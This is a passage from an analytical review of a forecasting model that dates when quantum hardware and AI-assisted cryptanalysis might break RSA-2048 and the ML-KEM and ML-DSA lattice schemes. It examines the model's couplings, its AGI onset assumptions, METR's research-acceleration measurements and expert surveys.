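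The simulation also excludes the possibility that AI finds nothing useful against lattices. On Track 3, the software coupling for ML-KEM-1024 ranges from about 1.09 to 1.81, never near zero. Grover and colleagues acknowledge that the simulation adds no evidence and only shows how uncertainty in the chosen inputs carries through to the dates.

### How much the couplings decide

Grover and colleagues set the couplings by judgment and accept that other analysts could reasonably choose other values. Nobody has measured how strongly AI research affects the difficulty of breaking ML-KEM.

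This choice accounts for most of the gap between Tracks 1 and 2 for ML-KEM-1024. The crossover comes almost 11 years earlier on Track 2, which has both faster AI progress and a software coupling 16 times as high (0.95 instead of 0.06). With only the faster AI progress, it would come in 2044.5, about a year and a half earlier than on Track 1. The other nine and a half years come from assuming that the same AI progress weakens lattice-based encryption far more.

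Once the coupling is large and AI's contribution compounds at 30% a year, the model's dates are not very sensitive to its inputs. Cutting ML-KEM-1024's coupling on Track 3 to a tenth, from 1.45 to 0.145, would delay the crossover only from 2032 to 2039. Similarly, in the paper's sensitivity tests, no single input moves the 2032 date by more than about 3.6 years, even over deliberately wide ranges. The dates are this stable because the model assumes exponential growth, so their stability is little evidence of whether such growth will occur.

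Track 0 is also a less neutral baseline than its label suggests. Its software coupling is zero, which removes human progress as well as AI progress, so only hardware advances and nobody improves lattice cryptanalysis for twenty years. The paper acknowledges that human lattice research has improved steadily for two decades and that its model attributes too much of the progress to AGI.

They more firmly defend the order in which the schemes are broken, calling it "a result, not an input". They tested this by searching for couplings that would make a lattice scheme break before RSA. To be broken first, ML-KEM-1024 would need either a hardware coupling above RSA's 0.92 or a Track 3 software coupling of about 4.48, three times the value they chose, so reasonable adjustments do not reverse the order.

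But according to the paper, the couplings were chosen so that hardware alone weakens only RSA, and the lattice schemes are affected only when the stronger AI tracks begin. The search shows that the equations still give the same order when these choices change. The reason to expect RSA to fall first, already known before the model was run, is that Shor's algorithm exists and no comparable attack on lattices does.

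### One starting line for every scheme

The common starting point of 317 years is harder to defend. Taken literally, it means that a 3,850-fold improvement, or about 12 bits, would be enough to break any of the schemes. But the best quantum estimate for ML-KEM-1024 is 2^232 operations, and removing 12 bits would still leave 2^220.

Grover and colleagues reply that the time axis is a normalised index that shows the trend within each scheme, and they warn against using it to compare the effort needed to attack different schemes. They also say that the one-month line is a fixed capability threshold, not a claim that an attack would take a month. The chart therefore shouldn't be read as giving literal attack times, but the crossover years still depend on the threshold, and the same threshold applies to a scheme with 232 bits of security as to one with 111.

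The table shows the effect of giving each scheme its own starting point. Elsewhere, the paper assumes that an attacker can perform 2^52 quantum operations in 2026. In the table's calculations, each scheme's distance from that figure replaces 3.585 in the Track 3 equation, with everything else unchanged.

| Scheme | Distance in bits | Distance in powers of ten | Published Track 3 date | Date with its own distance |
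|---|---|---|---|---|
| ML-DSA-44 | 59 | 18 | 2032.9 | 2038.4 |
| ML-KEM-768 hybrid | 114 | 34 | 2032.3 | 2040.0 |
| ML-KEM-1024 | 180 | 54 | 2032.3 | 2041.7 |

The dates become five to nine years later, and the order of the lattice schemes reverses. In the published results, ML-DSA-44 outlasts ML-KEM-1024 entirely because of the couplings, although it takes less than half as many bits of work to break. The later dates still depend on AI's contribution growing by 30% a year for more than a decade.

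The shared couplings also prevent the model from showing the benefit of larger keys. The Free Press Journal reports that the Cryptography Incident Review Group recommends using the highest security level each application can support, but the capability equation gives the ML-KEM-768 hybrid and ML-KEM-1024 identical dates.

### A separate formula for quantum hardware

For RSA-2048, Grover and colleagues check the date with a second formula. It divides the work of building a cryptographically relevant quantum computer into four engineering problems and calculates how many years each will take:

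years = ln(required improvement) / (acceleration × baseline rate)

The baseline rate is how fast the quantity improves, on a logarithmic scale, without extra help from AI. An acceleration of 1 means no extra help, and 2 means progress at twice the baseline rate. The attack needs all four problems solved, so it becomes possible only when the last one is solved.

| Problem | Improvement needed | Baseline rate per year | Years without AI | Year ready |
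|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of logical qubits | About 1,000 times | 1.1 | 6.3 | 2032 |
| Speed of error decoding | About 60 times | 1.0 | 4.1 | 2030 |
| Efficiency of error-correcting codes | About 3 times | 0.4 | 2.7 | 2029 |
| Accuracy of physical operations | About 3 times | 0.4 | 2.7 | 2029 |

The number of logical qubits takes longest to reach the required level. Dividing the natural logarithm of 1,000 (6.9) by 1.1 gives 6.3 years, which puts the date at 2032. With an acceleration of 1.3, the model's central value, the date becomes 2031, and with 2.0 it becomes 2029. The 2029 date also requires AI to speed up decoding, which would otherwise not be ready until 2030.

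This formula can be used to judge AI's work on codes and circuits. At the baseline rate, a tenfold cut in the number of logical qubits needed would bring an attack forward by 2.1 years, and halving the number would bring it forward by about seven and a half months. The GPT-6 Astra circuit that lowered the smallest design for RSA-2048 from 1,323 to 1,306 logical qubits would bring an attack forward by less than five days.

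A rate of 1.1 means the number of logical qubits triples every year. It comes from IBM's roadmap, which goes from about one logical qubit to 2,000 by 2033, with faster growth in the early years than later. The 2032 date therefore depends largely on IBM's plan, and it slips if IBM and its competitors fall behind.

They also say the acceleration factor should stay at 1 wherever nobody has measured a speed-up from AI. For decoding, they cite a learned decoder that makes fewer errors. They expect AI to matter more by reducing the number of qubits an attack needs, and estimates of that number have fallen. But they cite no measurement of AI's effect on it, and they acknowledge that this is the area with the least direct evidence that AI helps. Following their rule would leave the date at 2032.

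Without AI, the formula and the capability equation both put the breaking of RSA-2048 at around 2032. Grover and colleagues say they calibrated the two to match, so this agreement is not independent support for the date.

### How far a lattice attack would have to improve

For lattices the authors have another calculation, which uses the ordinary units of cryptanalysis and is the most informative part of the paper. An attack becomes affordable when

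(0.265 − Δ) × block size × (1 − ρ) ≤ budget

The left side is the quantum core-SVP estimate with two possible improvements. Δ is a reduction in the sieving exponent, which would make it faster to find short vectors inside a block. The dimension-collapse fraction, ρ, is the share by which an undiscovered insight would shrink the block. The budget is the number of quantum operations the attacker can run, in bits. In the model, it starts at 52 bits in 2026 and rises by 4 bits a year, so the number of operations doubles every three months and the budget reaches 80 bits in 2033.

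ML-KEM-1024 has a block size of 877. If the exponent doesn't change, the attack takes 0.265 × 877, or 232 bits. To meet the 2033 budget of 80 bits, an undiscovered insight would have to reduce the block size to 80/232, or 34%, of its original value, which is a collapse fraction of about 0.66. The collapse fraction is 0.52 for ML-KEM-768 and 0.17 for ML-DSA-44, but the ML-DSA-44 figure is for 2036, when the budget is 92 bits. With the 2033 budget it would be 0.28.

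The paper introduces ρ for the conjecture that someone might re-express a lattice in a low-dimensional geometric algebra where its hidden structure becomes visible. AI systems could search for such a representation, but nobody has found one for the lattices behind LWE. The paper also considers the Harrow–Hassidim–Lloyd algorithm, a fast quantum method for solving linear equations. The algorithm needs equations in which most coefficients are zero, but LWE equations have few zero coefficients and also contain noise. It also produces a quantum state rather than a list of numbers that an attacker could read. The paper concludes that the method could at most speed up one step of an attack.

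A collapse of this general kind has happened to HAWK, another lattice scheme. Claude's attack roughly halved the dimension, according to The Hacker News. That corresponds to a collapse fraction of 0.43 for HAWK-512 and 0.45 for HAWK-1024. The next table shows when the scenario model's budget would be enough to break each scheme after collapses of different sizes.

| Scheme | No collapse | 0.25 | 0.45, as for HAWK-1024 | 0.66 |
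|---|---|---|---|---|
| ML-KEM-1024 | 2071 | 2057 | 2045 | 2033 |
| ML-KEM-768 | 2054 | 2044 | 2036 | 2027 |
| ML-DSA-44 | 2041 | 2034 | 2028 | Before 2026 |

AI has found a way to cut the block size of a real scheme, HAWK, by nearly half, so a fraction of 0.45 is no longer far-fetched in itself. But the attack relied on information that HAWK publishes and the LWE schemes do not, so it doesn't provide a way to shrink the blocks of ML-KEM or ML-DSA.

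The first column shows two inconsistencies in the paper. Grover and colleagues say their lattice scenarios are void without a collapse, yet their budget reaches ML-DSA-44 in 2041 without one. The budget does not reach ML-KEM-1024 until 2071, but the Monte Carlo simulation without AGI has a median of 2048.8. In that year the budget would be about 143 bits and the attack needs 232, so the earlier date depends on an unstated collapse of about 0.38.

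The budget is also far too generous for the near future. The 2026 budget of 52 bits means 4.5 quadrillion quantum operations, about 700,000 times the number of Toffoli gates in Gidney's circuit for RSA-2048. Taken literally, that would make RSA-2048 breakable already. The 2033 budget is 2^80 operations, which would take a billion quantum computers 38 years at a million operations a second each. The paper does describe the budget as an aggressive scenario input, not a forecast. A smaller budget would require a larger collapse. At 50 bits, the fraction for ML-KEM-1024 rises from 0.66 to 0.78.

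Memory also makes the attack harder. The sieve must store a list of about 2^(0.2075 × block size) vectors, or 2^182 for ML-KEM-1024. After a collapse of 0.66, the list would still hold about seven billion billion vectors with some 300 entries each. At one byte per entry, that is about two billion terabytes. The formula leaves memory out, so the collapse fractions understate what an attacker would need, as the paper acknowledges. If quantum computers turn out not to speed up sieving, the exponent for ordinary computers, 0.292, applies instead, and the fraction for ML-KEM-1024 rises to 0.69.

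### The slow fall of the sieving exponent

Without a collapse, an attack on ML-KEM-1024 would still need 2^182 operations even if sieves improved as far as Grover and colleagues think possible. They take a quantum exponent of 0.2075 as the floor because a sieve has to write and read its whole list of vectors, so it cannot take fewer operations than the list has entries. Human cryptographers lowered the best quantum exponent from 0.2653 in 2015 to 0.2563 in 2023, and Grover and colleagues put the average rate at about 0.0012 a year. Starting from 0.265 in 2026, progress at that rate would reach the floor only around 2074. Reaching it by 2033 would take progress seven times as fast.

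The floor applies to sieves that combine vectors in pairs. Sieves that combine three at a time can store a shorter list, about 2^(0.1887 × block size), but the known ones take longer to run. Researchers have not proved that the floor applies to every possible method.

The historical rate also depends on the period chosen. Between 2008 and 2016, the exponent for ordinary computers fell by about 0.015 a year, nearly 13 times the paper's rate. At that speed, the quantum exponent would reach its floor in less than four years. Progress in this field has come in bursts, so an average over eight slow years is a weak guide to what AI could do. The 2^182 figure is the stronger part of the argument because it holds however quickly the exponent falls. Better sieves of the known kind would not bring ML-KEM-1024 within an 80-bit budget.

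To model faster research, the authors use the research-acceleration factor, R, the number of years of human cryptanalytic progress that AI delivers in one calendar year:

Δ = Δmax × (1 − e^(−R × (t − 2028)))

Δmax is the largest possible reduction in the exponent, 0.0575 if the exponent can fall all the way to the floor. By definition, R = 1 should reproduce human progress, about 0.0012 a year, but in the formula it gives a reduction of 0.036 in the first year, 30 times as much. R would have to be about 0.02 to match the historical rate. Anyone who measured AI's speed relative to human researchers and used the result as R would get dates that are far too early.

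### Attacks the cost formula cannot represent

The model calculates the bits of work in an attack by multiplying the block size by a constant, so the work itself grows exponentially with block size. A lower exponent or a collapsed dimension changes the constant but leaves the growth exponential. Two kinds of result from late 2026 do not fit this formula: Anthropic's quasi-polynomial quantum algorithm, and the slightly subexponential attacks that followed OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

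At a single key size, the work an attack needs corresponds to a collapse fraction. A new method that broke ML-KEM-1024 in 2^100 operations, for example, would have a fraction of 0.57. But the fraction changes with key size. In the earlier invented example, the old method needs 2^n operations and the quasi-polynomial one needs n^(16 log₂ n). At n = 4,096, the new method needs 2,304 bits of work instead of 4,096, which gives a fraction of 0.44, but other sizes give very different fractions.

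| Size n | Equivalent collapse fraction |
|---|---|
| 256 | −3.0 |
| 1,024 | −0.56 |
| 4,096 | 0.44 |
| 65,536 | 0.94 |

One discovery produces four different fractions, and the two negative ones are outside the model's permitted range. At small sizes an attacker would keep using the old method, and the model would record no change.

The model correctly records no change for the keys in use today. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Says It Found A Theoretical Way To Crack Encryption* (2026) quotes a statement in which Anthropic said that its attempts to extend the algorithm into a practical threat had failed. If the refinements that the Cryptography Incident Review Group expects reduced the resources needed to attack keys of the sizes in use, the model's users would have to replace the formula, because adjusting Δ or ρ would fit one key size and give wrong estimates for the others.

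### What could prove the model wrong

Grover and colleagues list conditions under which readers should discard the model's curves. If AI produces no lasting improvement in cryptanalysis, or nobody finds a way to collapse the lattice dimension, the lattice dates no longer apply and only the threat to RSA and elliptic curves remains. If AGI arrives later than 2028, the dates that depend on it slip by about the same amount. If quantum hardware stalls, RSA lasts longer. In the scenario without AGI, lowering hardware growth from 20% to 5% a year moves the RSA-2048 date from 2032.5 to 2035.3.

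The paper also proposes updating the model at least once a year and keeping the old versions, so readers can see how accurate earlier dates were. The code is public, and an independent reproduction in August 2026 matched every figure in the Monte Carlo table to within 0.28 years. The paper distinguishes this from validation, since it shows only that others can repeat the calculation. The model's first testable crossover is RSA-2048 in about 2030.

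The paper points out that its dates agree with expert surveys, government deadlines and companies' roadmaps. The agreement with IBM's roadmap and Google's qubit estimates is weak evidence for the dates, because the model's hardware inputs are based on both.

The model's hardware inputs will be fairly easy to check over time. The paper lists five things to watch: the number of qubits, the rate of logical errors, the speed of decoders, the production of the special quantum states that Toffoli gates consume, and published estimates of the machine an attack needs. Each corresponds to an input that can be revised.

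None of the five is about lattice cryptanalysis, although all the early lattice dates depend on AI-assisted cryptanalysis. For lattices, the paper says only that the threat should be taken more seriously if someone demonstrates a collapse fraction above zero, and less seriously if someone refutes the conjecture or proves a limit that rules it out. The four tracks also range from a break in 2032 to none before 2046, so almost any outcome would be consistent with one of them. Block sizes would be a better gauge, since cryptographers already publish them for every serious attack. A fall from 877 to 800 for ML-KEM-1024 would be a measured collapse fraction of 0.09, and the published record would show whether AI was speeding up such reductions.

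The model also leaves out flaws in the software that runs a scheme, which attackers can exploit without a quantum computer. Grover and colleagues think someone is more likely to compromise a deployed post-quantum system through such a flaw before 2035 than to break the lattices themselves.

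## The assumed arrival date of AGI and the speed of research after it

Human cryptanalysts improve lattice attacks slowly. With human progress and better hardware alone, the EnQuanta equations put ML-KEM-1024's crossover at about 2044.7, even with Track 3's high software coupling. Any earlier date depends on when AI starts to add to that progress and how much it adds each year. The model sets the AGI onset year at 2028. The amount AI adds each year matters more, and nobody has measured it for cryptanalysis.

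### Where 2028 comes from

Grover and colleagues base their assumed arrival year for AGI mainly on forecasts by people who build AI. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, projected that "powerful AI" would arrive in 2026 or 2027, and the company told the US government to expect it before the end of 2028. Google DeepMind's chief AGI scientist has said for more than a decade that AGI has a roughly 50% chance of arriving by 2028, while DeepMind's chief executive estimates five to ten years. The head of Microsoft AI expects human-level performance on most professional computer work by about 2027, which is a less demanding standard than AGI. A former OpenAI researcher calls AGI by 2027 plausible.

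Grover and colleagues contrast these forecasts with one prominent dissenting view, that AGI would need different architectures from today's large language models and would take longer. They accept that most of the forecasters they cite are interested parties, and they keep Track 0 for readers who reject the premise.

The dissent does not affect the Monte Carlo simulation, however. On the AGI tracks, each run draws the onset from a triangular distribution that starts at 2027, peaks at 2028 and ends at 2031. Three-quarters of the draws fall after 2028, which helps explain why the simulation's median for ML-KEM-1024 on Track 3 is 2033.0 instead of 2032.3. Only one draw in twelve falls after 2030.

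The paper is also unclear about when in 2028 AGI arrives. The text puts it at the end of the year, but in the equations AI starts to have an effect at 2028.0. If the decimals are ordinary calendar dates, 2028.0 is the start of the year, and moving the onset to the end of the year would move the crossover to 2033.2.

### Forecasts of different events

Forecasters on Metaculus predict when the first general AI system will be announced. To qualify, according to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, a system must withstand a questioner who is trying to expose it as a machine, and it must have robotic skills such as assembling a car from instructions. Codebreaking requires neither ability. A copy of the site's early 2026 figures on Longterm Wiki shows about 1,800 forecasters expecting this system in August 2032. Another Longterm Wiki page gives Metaculus's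 median as November 2027, probably for an easier definition.

Both readings predate the mathematical results of summer and autumn 2026, and the forecasts can change a lot. In 2023 The Decoder reported that the date for the harder definition had moved from mid-2057 to October 2031 within a year.

Longterm Wiki combines more than 9,300 predictions of when AGI will arrive, drawn from expert surveys, prediction markets and statements by laboratory leaders. The medians range from 2027 to 2045, partly because people mean different things by AGI.

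Published timeline models often date a narrower event, the automation of AI research. The *February 2026 progress report* from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, describes one model that estimates the time until AI does nearly all AI research and development. Benjamin Todd extrapolated Anthropic's internal data and concluded that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might almost fully automate it by the end of that year, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. OpenAI has a less ambitious goal for March 2028, a model that can advance deep learning and alignment research, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*.

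Ramez Naam is more sceptical. He argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI handling much shorter tasks than the influential forecasts imply, and that the gap is widening.

| Forecast | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Todd's extrapolation | Near-full automation of Anthropic's research | End of 2027 |
| OpenAI's goal | A model that advances AI research | March 2028 |
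| Metaculus, early 2026 | A general AI system, including robotics | August 2032 |
| Longterm Wiki's overview | AGI, under various definitions | Medians from 2027 to 2045 |

The model depends on when AI starts to reduce the resources needed to attack a particular scheme, and none of these is quite that event. It could come before AGI, because a program can check a recovered key and cryptanalysis doesn't require robotics. It could also come later, because AI that excels at the programming and experiments of AI research may still lack a useful idea about lattices.

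### Moving the onset

Grover and colleagues tested a two-year delay in the arrival of AGI, from 2028 to 2030, which moves the crossover for ML-KEM-1024 on Track 3 from 2032.3 to 2034.1. The rows for 2035 and 2040 below are this reference's own calculations from the published equations, with only the arrival date changed.

| AGI onset | Crossover for ML-KEM-1024 | Years after onset | Years of secrecy for a message sent in January 2031 |
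|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 2032.3 | 4.3 | 1.3 |
| 2030 | 2034.1 | 4.1 | 3.1 |
| 2035 | 2038.4 | 3.4 | 7.4 |
| 2040 | 2042.2 | 2.2 | 11.2 |

A later onset leaves a shorter interval before the crossover, because the other terms keep growing before AI contributes. With an onset in 2040, AI supplies only 31% of the capability needed at the crossover. Quantum hardware supplies 43%, but hardware growth of that size would not make any known quantum attack on lattices practical. The rows with later onsets are therefore even more speculative than the first. An onset after 2044.7 has no effect, because the curve has already crossed the threshold by then.

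The last column starts just after the US deadline for moving the most important federal systems to post-quantum key establishment. On Track 3, an agency that met this deadline with ML-KEM-1024 alone would protect a ten-year secret only if AGI arrived in the late 2030s or later. If AGI arrived in August 2032, the date forecast on Metaculus, the crossover would come at 2036.4 and the secret would be safe for a little over five years.

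A late AGI date is no reason to postpone the move away from RSA, because when RSA can be broken depends mostly on quantum hardware. Even if AGI never came, RSA-2048 would cross over at 2031.9 with Track 3's coupling.

The arrival date of AGI matters for a second migration, from lattices to a scheme with a different mathematical basis. The clinic in the earlier example, which needs ten years of secrecy and four years to migrate, would have to start 14 years before the crossover. With AGI in 2028 it should have started in 2018, and with AGI in 2035 it should have started in 2024. Starting at the end of 2026 would be early enough only if AGI arrived after about 2038. Few organisations will migrate twice because of one aggressive scenario, but adding a second kind of post-quantum scheme for the longest-lived secrets would cover the same risk.

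### Cryptanalysis before the switch

The equations give AI no role in cryptanalysis before 2028, but in 2026 AI systems found the attack on HAWK and a new quantum algorithm for structured lattices, and helped find several other attacks. The model can account for such work only through its term for progress before AGI, which is 0.04 a year. For ML-KEM-1024 on Track 3, that comes to about 0.19 bits a year, whereas the attack on HAWK-512 removed 42 bits at once.

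None of the published results, however, reduced the computing resources needed to attack ML-KEM at standard sizes. The model estimates when attacks on particular schemes will arrive, not AI's general skill at cryptanalysis, so AI's published contribution for ML-KEM is still zero, which matches the switch's setting.

Starting the AI term earlier makes this disagreement observable. If AI had begun to contribute at the start of 2026 at Track 3's rate, the equations would put the crossover at 2030.5. Taken literally, they would also imply that the work needed to attack ML-KEM-1024 would fall by a factor of 2.7 (1.4 bits) within the first year.

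Nobody has published such a saving, but a year without one is weak evidence against an early start, because improvements this small may come in occasional jumps. With an early start at Track 3's strength, the expected saving would grow to 5.8 bits by the end of 2028, equivalent to a fall in block size from 877 to about 855. If nothing like that has appeared by then, such a start will look unlikely.

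The on-off switch poorly describes how AI entered cryptanalysis, but replacing it with a gradual effect could make the break earlier or later. Combining Track 2's slower growth with Track 3's coupling, starting in 2026, gives a crossover at 2031.6, some months earlier than the published date.

### Measuring the research-acceleration factor

The research-acceleration factor is measurable in principle, but the best measurement so far is of AI research, not cryptanalysis. From August to October 2026, METR examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

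Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's estimate that about 80% of the current acceleration comes from the use of AI. If research runs at twice the old pace, AI would account for a rise to about 1.8 times the old pace. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It also said the doubling might be an overestimate, because the index covers tasks that are easy to check and progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow.

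Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of the conclusions but wrote that it is hard to say exactly how much AI speeds up research.

Researchers' own estimates are much larger. In informal polls, Anthropic staff who used the best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and an individual's productivity gain is not the same as the company's. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample and its framing, and noted that people struggle to give calibrated answers to such questions.

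Track 3's equations imply a research-acceleration factor, though the paper does not state one. In the first year after AGI, AI adds 0.30 to the software term and people add 0.04, so research runs at 8.5 times the human pace. By the fifth year, it runs at 22 times the human pace. The next table replaces this rising speed with a constant one from 2028 onwards and keeps Track 3's coupling.

| Research speed after 2028 | Crossover for ML-KEM-1024 |
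|---|---|
| Human pace | 2044.7 |
| 2 times | 2042.8 |
| 3 times | 2041.0 |
| 10 times | 2033.5 |
| Track 3, 8.5 times and rising | 2032.3 |

Doubling the speed of research, as Anthropic may have done for its own models, would bring the crossover forward by less than two years. Switching from a steady doubling to Track 3 moves the date by more than ten years, while delaying AGI from 2028 to 2030 moves it by less than two. Grover and colleagues call the arrival date of AGI the most important input for dates that depend on AI, but their sensitivity tests covered only growth rates close to 30% a year.

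These multiples depend on the figure for human progress, which looks too low. In the paper's own history of quantum sieving, the exponent falls by about 0.0012 a year. At a block size of 877, that saves 1.05 bits a year, more than five times the 0.19 bits used in its equations. Against this faster baseline, Track 3 needs research to run at only 2.4 times the human pace in the first year and about 5 times in the fifth. The first-year figure is within METR's range of 1.3 to 3. A measured doubling therefore supports the start of Track 3 if the faster baseline is right, but falls far short of it if the slower one is.

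Advances in sieving are too rare to show quickly whether research has sped up. After 2015, researchers improved the quantum sieving exponent twice in eight years. If such advances arrive at random, the chance of seeing at least one in any two years is 39% at that pace and 63% at double the pace. One new result in two years, or none, would therefore not distinguish the two paces. Researchers would learn more by also tracking smaller savings in published attack estimates and recording how much AI contributed to each.

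### Time horizons

METR's time horizon measures a different quantity, the difficulty of the tasks AI can finish. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR times skilled people on each task, then fits a curve to an AI agent's success rate against those times. The 50% horizon is the human completion time at which the curve gives a 50% success rate. It is not how long the agent can work unattended, and agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

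Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, doubling about every 3.6 months. If the trend held, the horizon would reach 2,000 hours, or one person's working year, after 6.2 more doublings, in about October 2028. That date is close to the EnQuanta onset, and it comes from sources with less at stake than the developers who have made statements about AGI.

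Data from real research give a later date. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own in October, up from 23% in March, and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from 13%. Fitting a curve like METR's to these figures gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October, a doubling every five months. At that rate, the horizon would reach a working year near the end of 2030. The date is rough because each curve is fitted to only two points, but the gap between two hours and 27 hours supports Naam's complaint about benchmarks.

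OpenAI also found that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks in monitoring training runs but only 25% of those in writing code to run finished models. METR warns that its tasks are cleaner than ordinary work and that performance drops when people judge the whole result instead of relying on an automatic score. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the benchmark doesn't show much, because its tasks are too contrived and its human sample is too small and unrepresentative.

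Time horizons can also understate what AI can do. In March 2026 Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that agents had built imperfect versions of browsers and compilers that would take people weeks or months. Those projects were very well specified. Attacking a known scheme also has a clear test of success, but unlike with those projects, nobody knows whether a solution exists.

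### Work that has to happen in order

A company can run thousands of AI agents at once, but a thousand agents can't finish a ten-year line of research in three days, because each step depends on what the previous one revealed. METR defines long tasks in the same way. It does not count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, because many people could solve them in parallel.

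Some work in cryptanalysis can be done in parallel, and some depends on earlier results. Agents can try hundreds of possible symmetries of a lattice at once. But Claude's attack on HAWK needed a method that other researchers had published only in 2025, and that method built on earlier studies. More agents in 2020 might have reached each step sooner, but they would still have had to work through the steps in order.

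The slowest step limits how much research can speed up. In the seven-round AES project, discovery took a week and checking then took nearly a month, so finding the attack ten times faster would have shortened the work only from about five weeks to just over four.

Thomas Kwa applies this reasoning to Anthropic's own research and argues that producing much more code doesn't necessarily speed up research by the same factor. If programming takes half of a researcher's time and nothing can replace the other half, perfect programming tools at most double the researcher's output. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions. Researchers can also partly avoid the limit by changing how they work, for example by running many small experiments instead of thinking carefully about one.

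AI also speeds up steps that must be done in order, since an agent often finishes a task in a fraction of the time a person needs. If AI could check proofs as reliably as it finds attacks, the month of verification would shrink too. How much research can accelerate therefore depends on what share of the total time goes to steps that still need people or long computations.

METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) describes a pilot survey, conducted with the Forecasting Research Institute, that asked eight AI forecasting experts and ten "superforecasters" (people with strong records in prediction) to suppose that AI matched top human researchers by 2027. They then estimated the chance that AI progress would become more than three times as fast. The survey therefore treated AI's ability and the speed of progress as separate questions, whereas in the EnQuanta equations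 the arrival of AGI automatically brings acceleration.

### Whether ideas become harder to find

Speeding up research yields fewer extra discoveries if each discovery takes more effort than the one before. Suppose the first improvement to an attack takes one year of human work, the second two years, the third four, and so on. Fifteen years of work would then yield four improvements, and 150 years of work would yield seven.

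The history of lattice sieves partly fits this pattern. The exponent for ordinary computers fell quickly until 2016 but has not changed in the ten years since. The exponent for the known kind of quantum sieve also has a lower limit, so AI could reduce it only so far by refining that method.

A new approach not based on sieving, such as Anthropic's quantum algorithm of November 2026, can restart the sequence. METR saw no strong diminishing returns in AI research at Anthropic and no major bottleneck for the next 12 months, though its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation. AI research can also use more computing power and data, whereas progress on a fixed mathematical problem may depend on one idea that does not exist.

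Grover and colleagues include both possibilities in their paper without choosing between them. In their formula for the sieving exponent, each year of AI research achieves less than the last as the exponent approaches its floor. But the published dates are based on their capability equation, in which each year of AI research on Track 3 achieves 30% more than the last, without limit.

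## Expert surveys, past breaks and personal predictions

Forecasters can also estimate when public-key encryption might be broken without modelling AI research, by surveying experts, working out how often earlier schemes failed, or relying on the judgment of people who know the field. Experts in the latest survey gave, on average, a 28% to 49% chance that a quantum computer will be able to break RSA-2048 within ten years. There is no comparable survey on AI-assisted attacks, and estimates based on past breaks range from a few per cent to near certainty.

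### The Global Risk Institute's surveys

The Global Risk Institute, a Canadian organisation that serves the financial industry, has published a survey of quantum-computing experts every year since 2019. Its authors are Michele Mosca, who devised the inequality about migration times, and Marco Piani. Both disclose that they work for evolutionQ, which sells quantum-safe products. They try to keep the original respondents and recruit others from a list of more than a hundred leading researchers.

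The main question has stayed the same throughout. Respondents estimate how likely it is that someone will build a quantum computer able to factor a 2,048-bit number in less than 24 hours (Mosca and Piani, *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2024*, 2024). For each of the next 5, 10, 15, 20 and 30 years, they choose one of seven ranges, from below 1% to above 99%. Because the middle range is wide, from 30% to 70%, Mosca and Piani calculate two averages, one from the bottom of each chosen range and one from the top.

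The latest edition, Mosca and Piani's *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025*, gives a chance of 28% to 49% within ten years and 51% to 70% within 15. In the 2024 survey the figures were 19% to 34% and 39% to 62%. These are averages, and the 26 experts in the latest survey disagreed strongly. Seven put the ten-year chance below 5%, six between 5% and 30%, seven at around 50% and six above 70%.

The upper ten-year estimate was 31% in 2023, according to Mosca and Piani's *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2024 Executive Summary* (2024), so the jump from 34% to 49% is much larger than the previous year's rise. Part of the 15-point jump occurs because each new survey's ten-year window ends a year later. In the 2024 answers, the upper estimate rose by an average of nearly six points a year between the 10-year and 15-year marks. Subtracting those six points leaves about nine that could reflect changes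 of mind or changes in the panel.

Ivezic (2026), in a review also titled *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025*, warns that a few experts changing their answers can move the averages noticeably. In a panel of 26, one expert who switches from "unlikely" to "about 50%" adds 1.5 points to the upper figure, so about six such switches would explain the nine-point rise. The panel has also shrunk from 37 experts in 2023 to 26, and departures could account for some of the rise. None of the 26 is based in China.

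The survey closed before the hardware estimates of early 2026, which cut the number of qubits needed to break RSA-2048 to about 100,000, so the same experts might well give higher figures now. The 24-hour limit lowers the survey's figures because it excludes slower machines that would still be a practical threat. Gidney's design, for example, would take five days, and a spy with recorded traffic could wait that long.

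None of the main questions in the 2024 survey mentions AI, attacks by ordinary computers or attacks on lattices. Ivezic points out that the latest survey has no question about elliptic curves either, although quantum computers will probably break them before RSA-2048. One question in 2024 was about where unexpected progress might come from, and the options were quantum algorithms, hardware, error correction, modular designs and compilation. AI could speed up several of these, and some respondents may have taken that into account, but their answers don't show how much.

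Grover and colleagues describe their scenario dates as consistent with expert surveys, but their simulation gives much higher probabilities than the experts do. Even without AGI, RSA-2048 crosses over by 2035 in 95% of the simulation's runs, whereas the experts' upper average is 49% for about the same date.

The surveys have almost no track record yet. The five-year windows of the first surveys have closed without a break, but the experts had expected that. The upper average for a break within five years was 14% in 2024, the highest up to then. The first ten-year window closes in 2029.

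### SIKE and the other broken candidates

The surveys leave out attacks run on ordinary computers, but some past breaks were of this kind. SIKE, for example, failed suddenly. Its secret is a path of small steps from one elliptic curve to another, and the public key reveals the curve at the end. Finding a path between two such curves is still hard, as far as anyone knows, but the key exchange also required each side to publish where its path sends certain known points.

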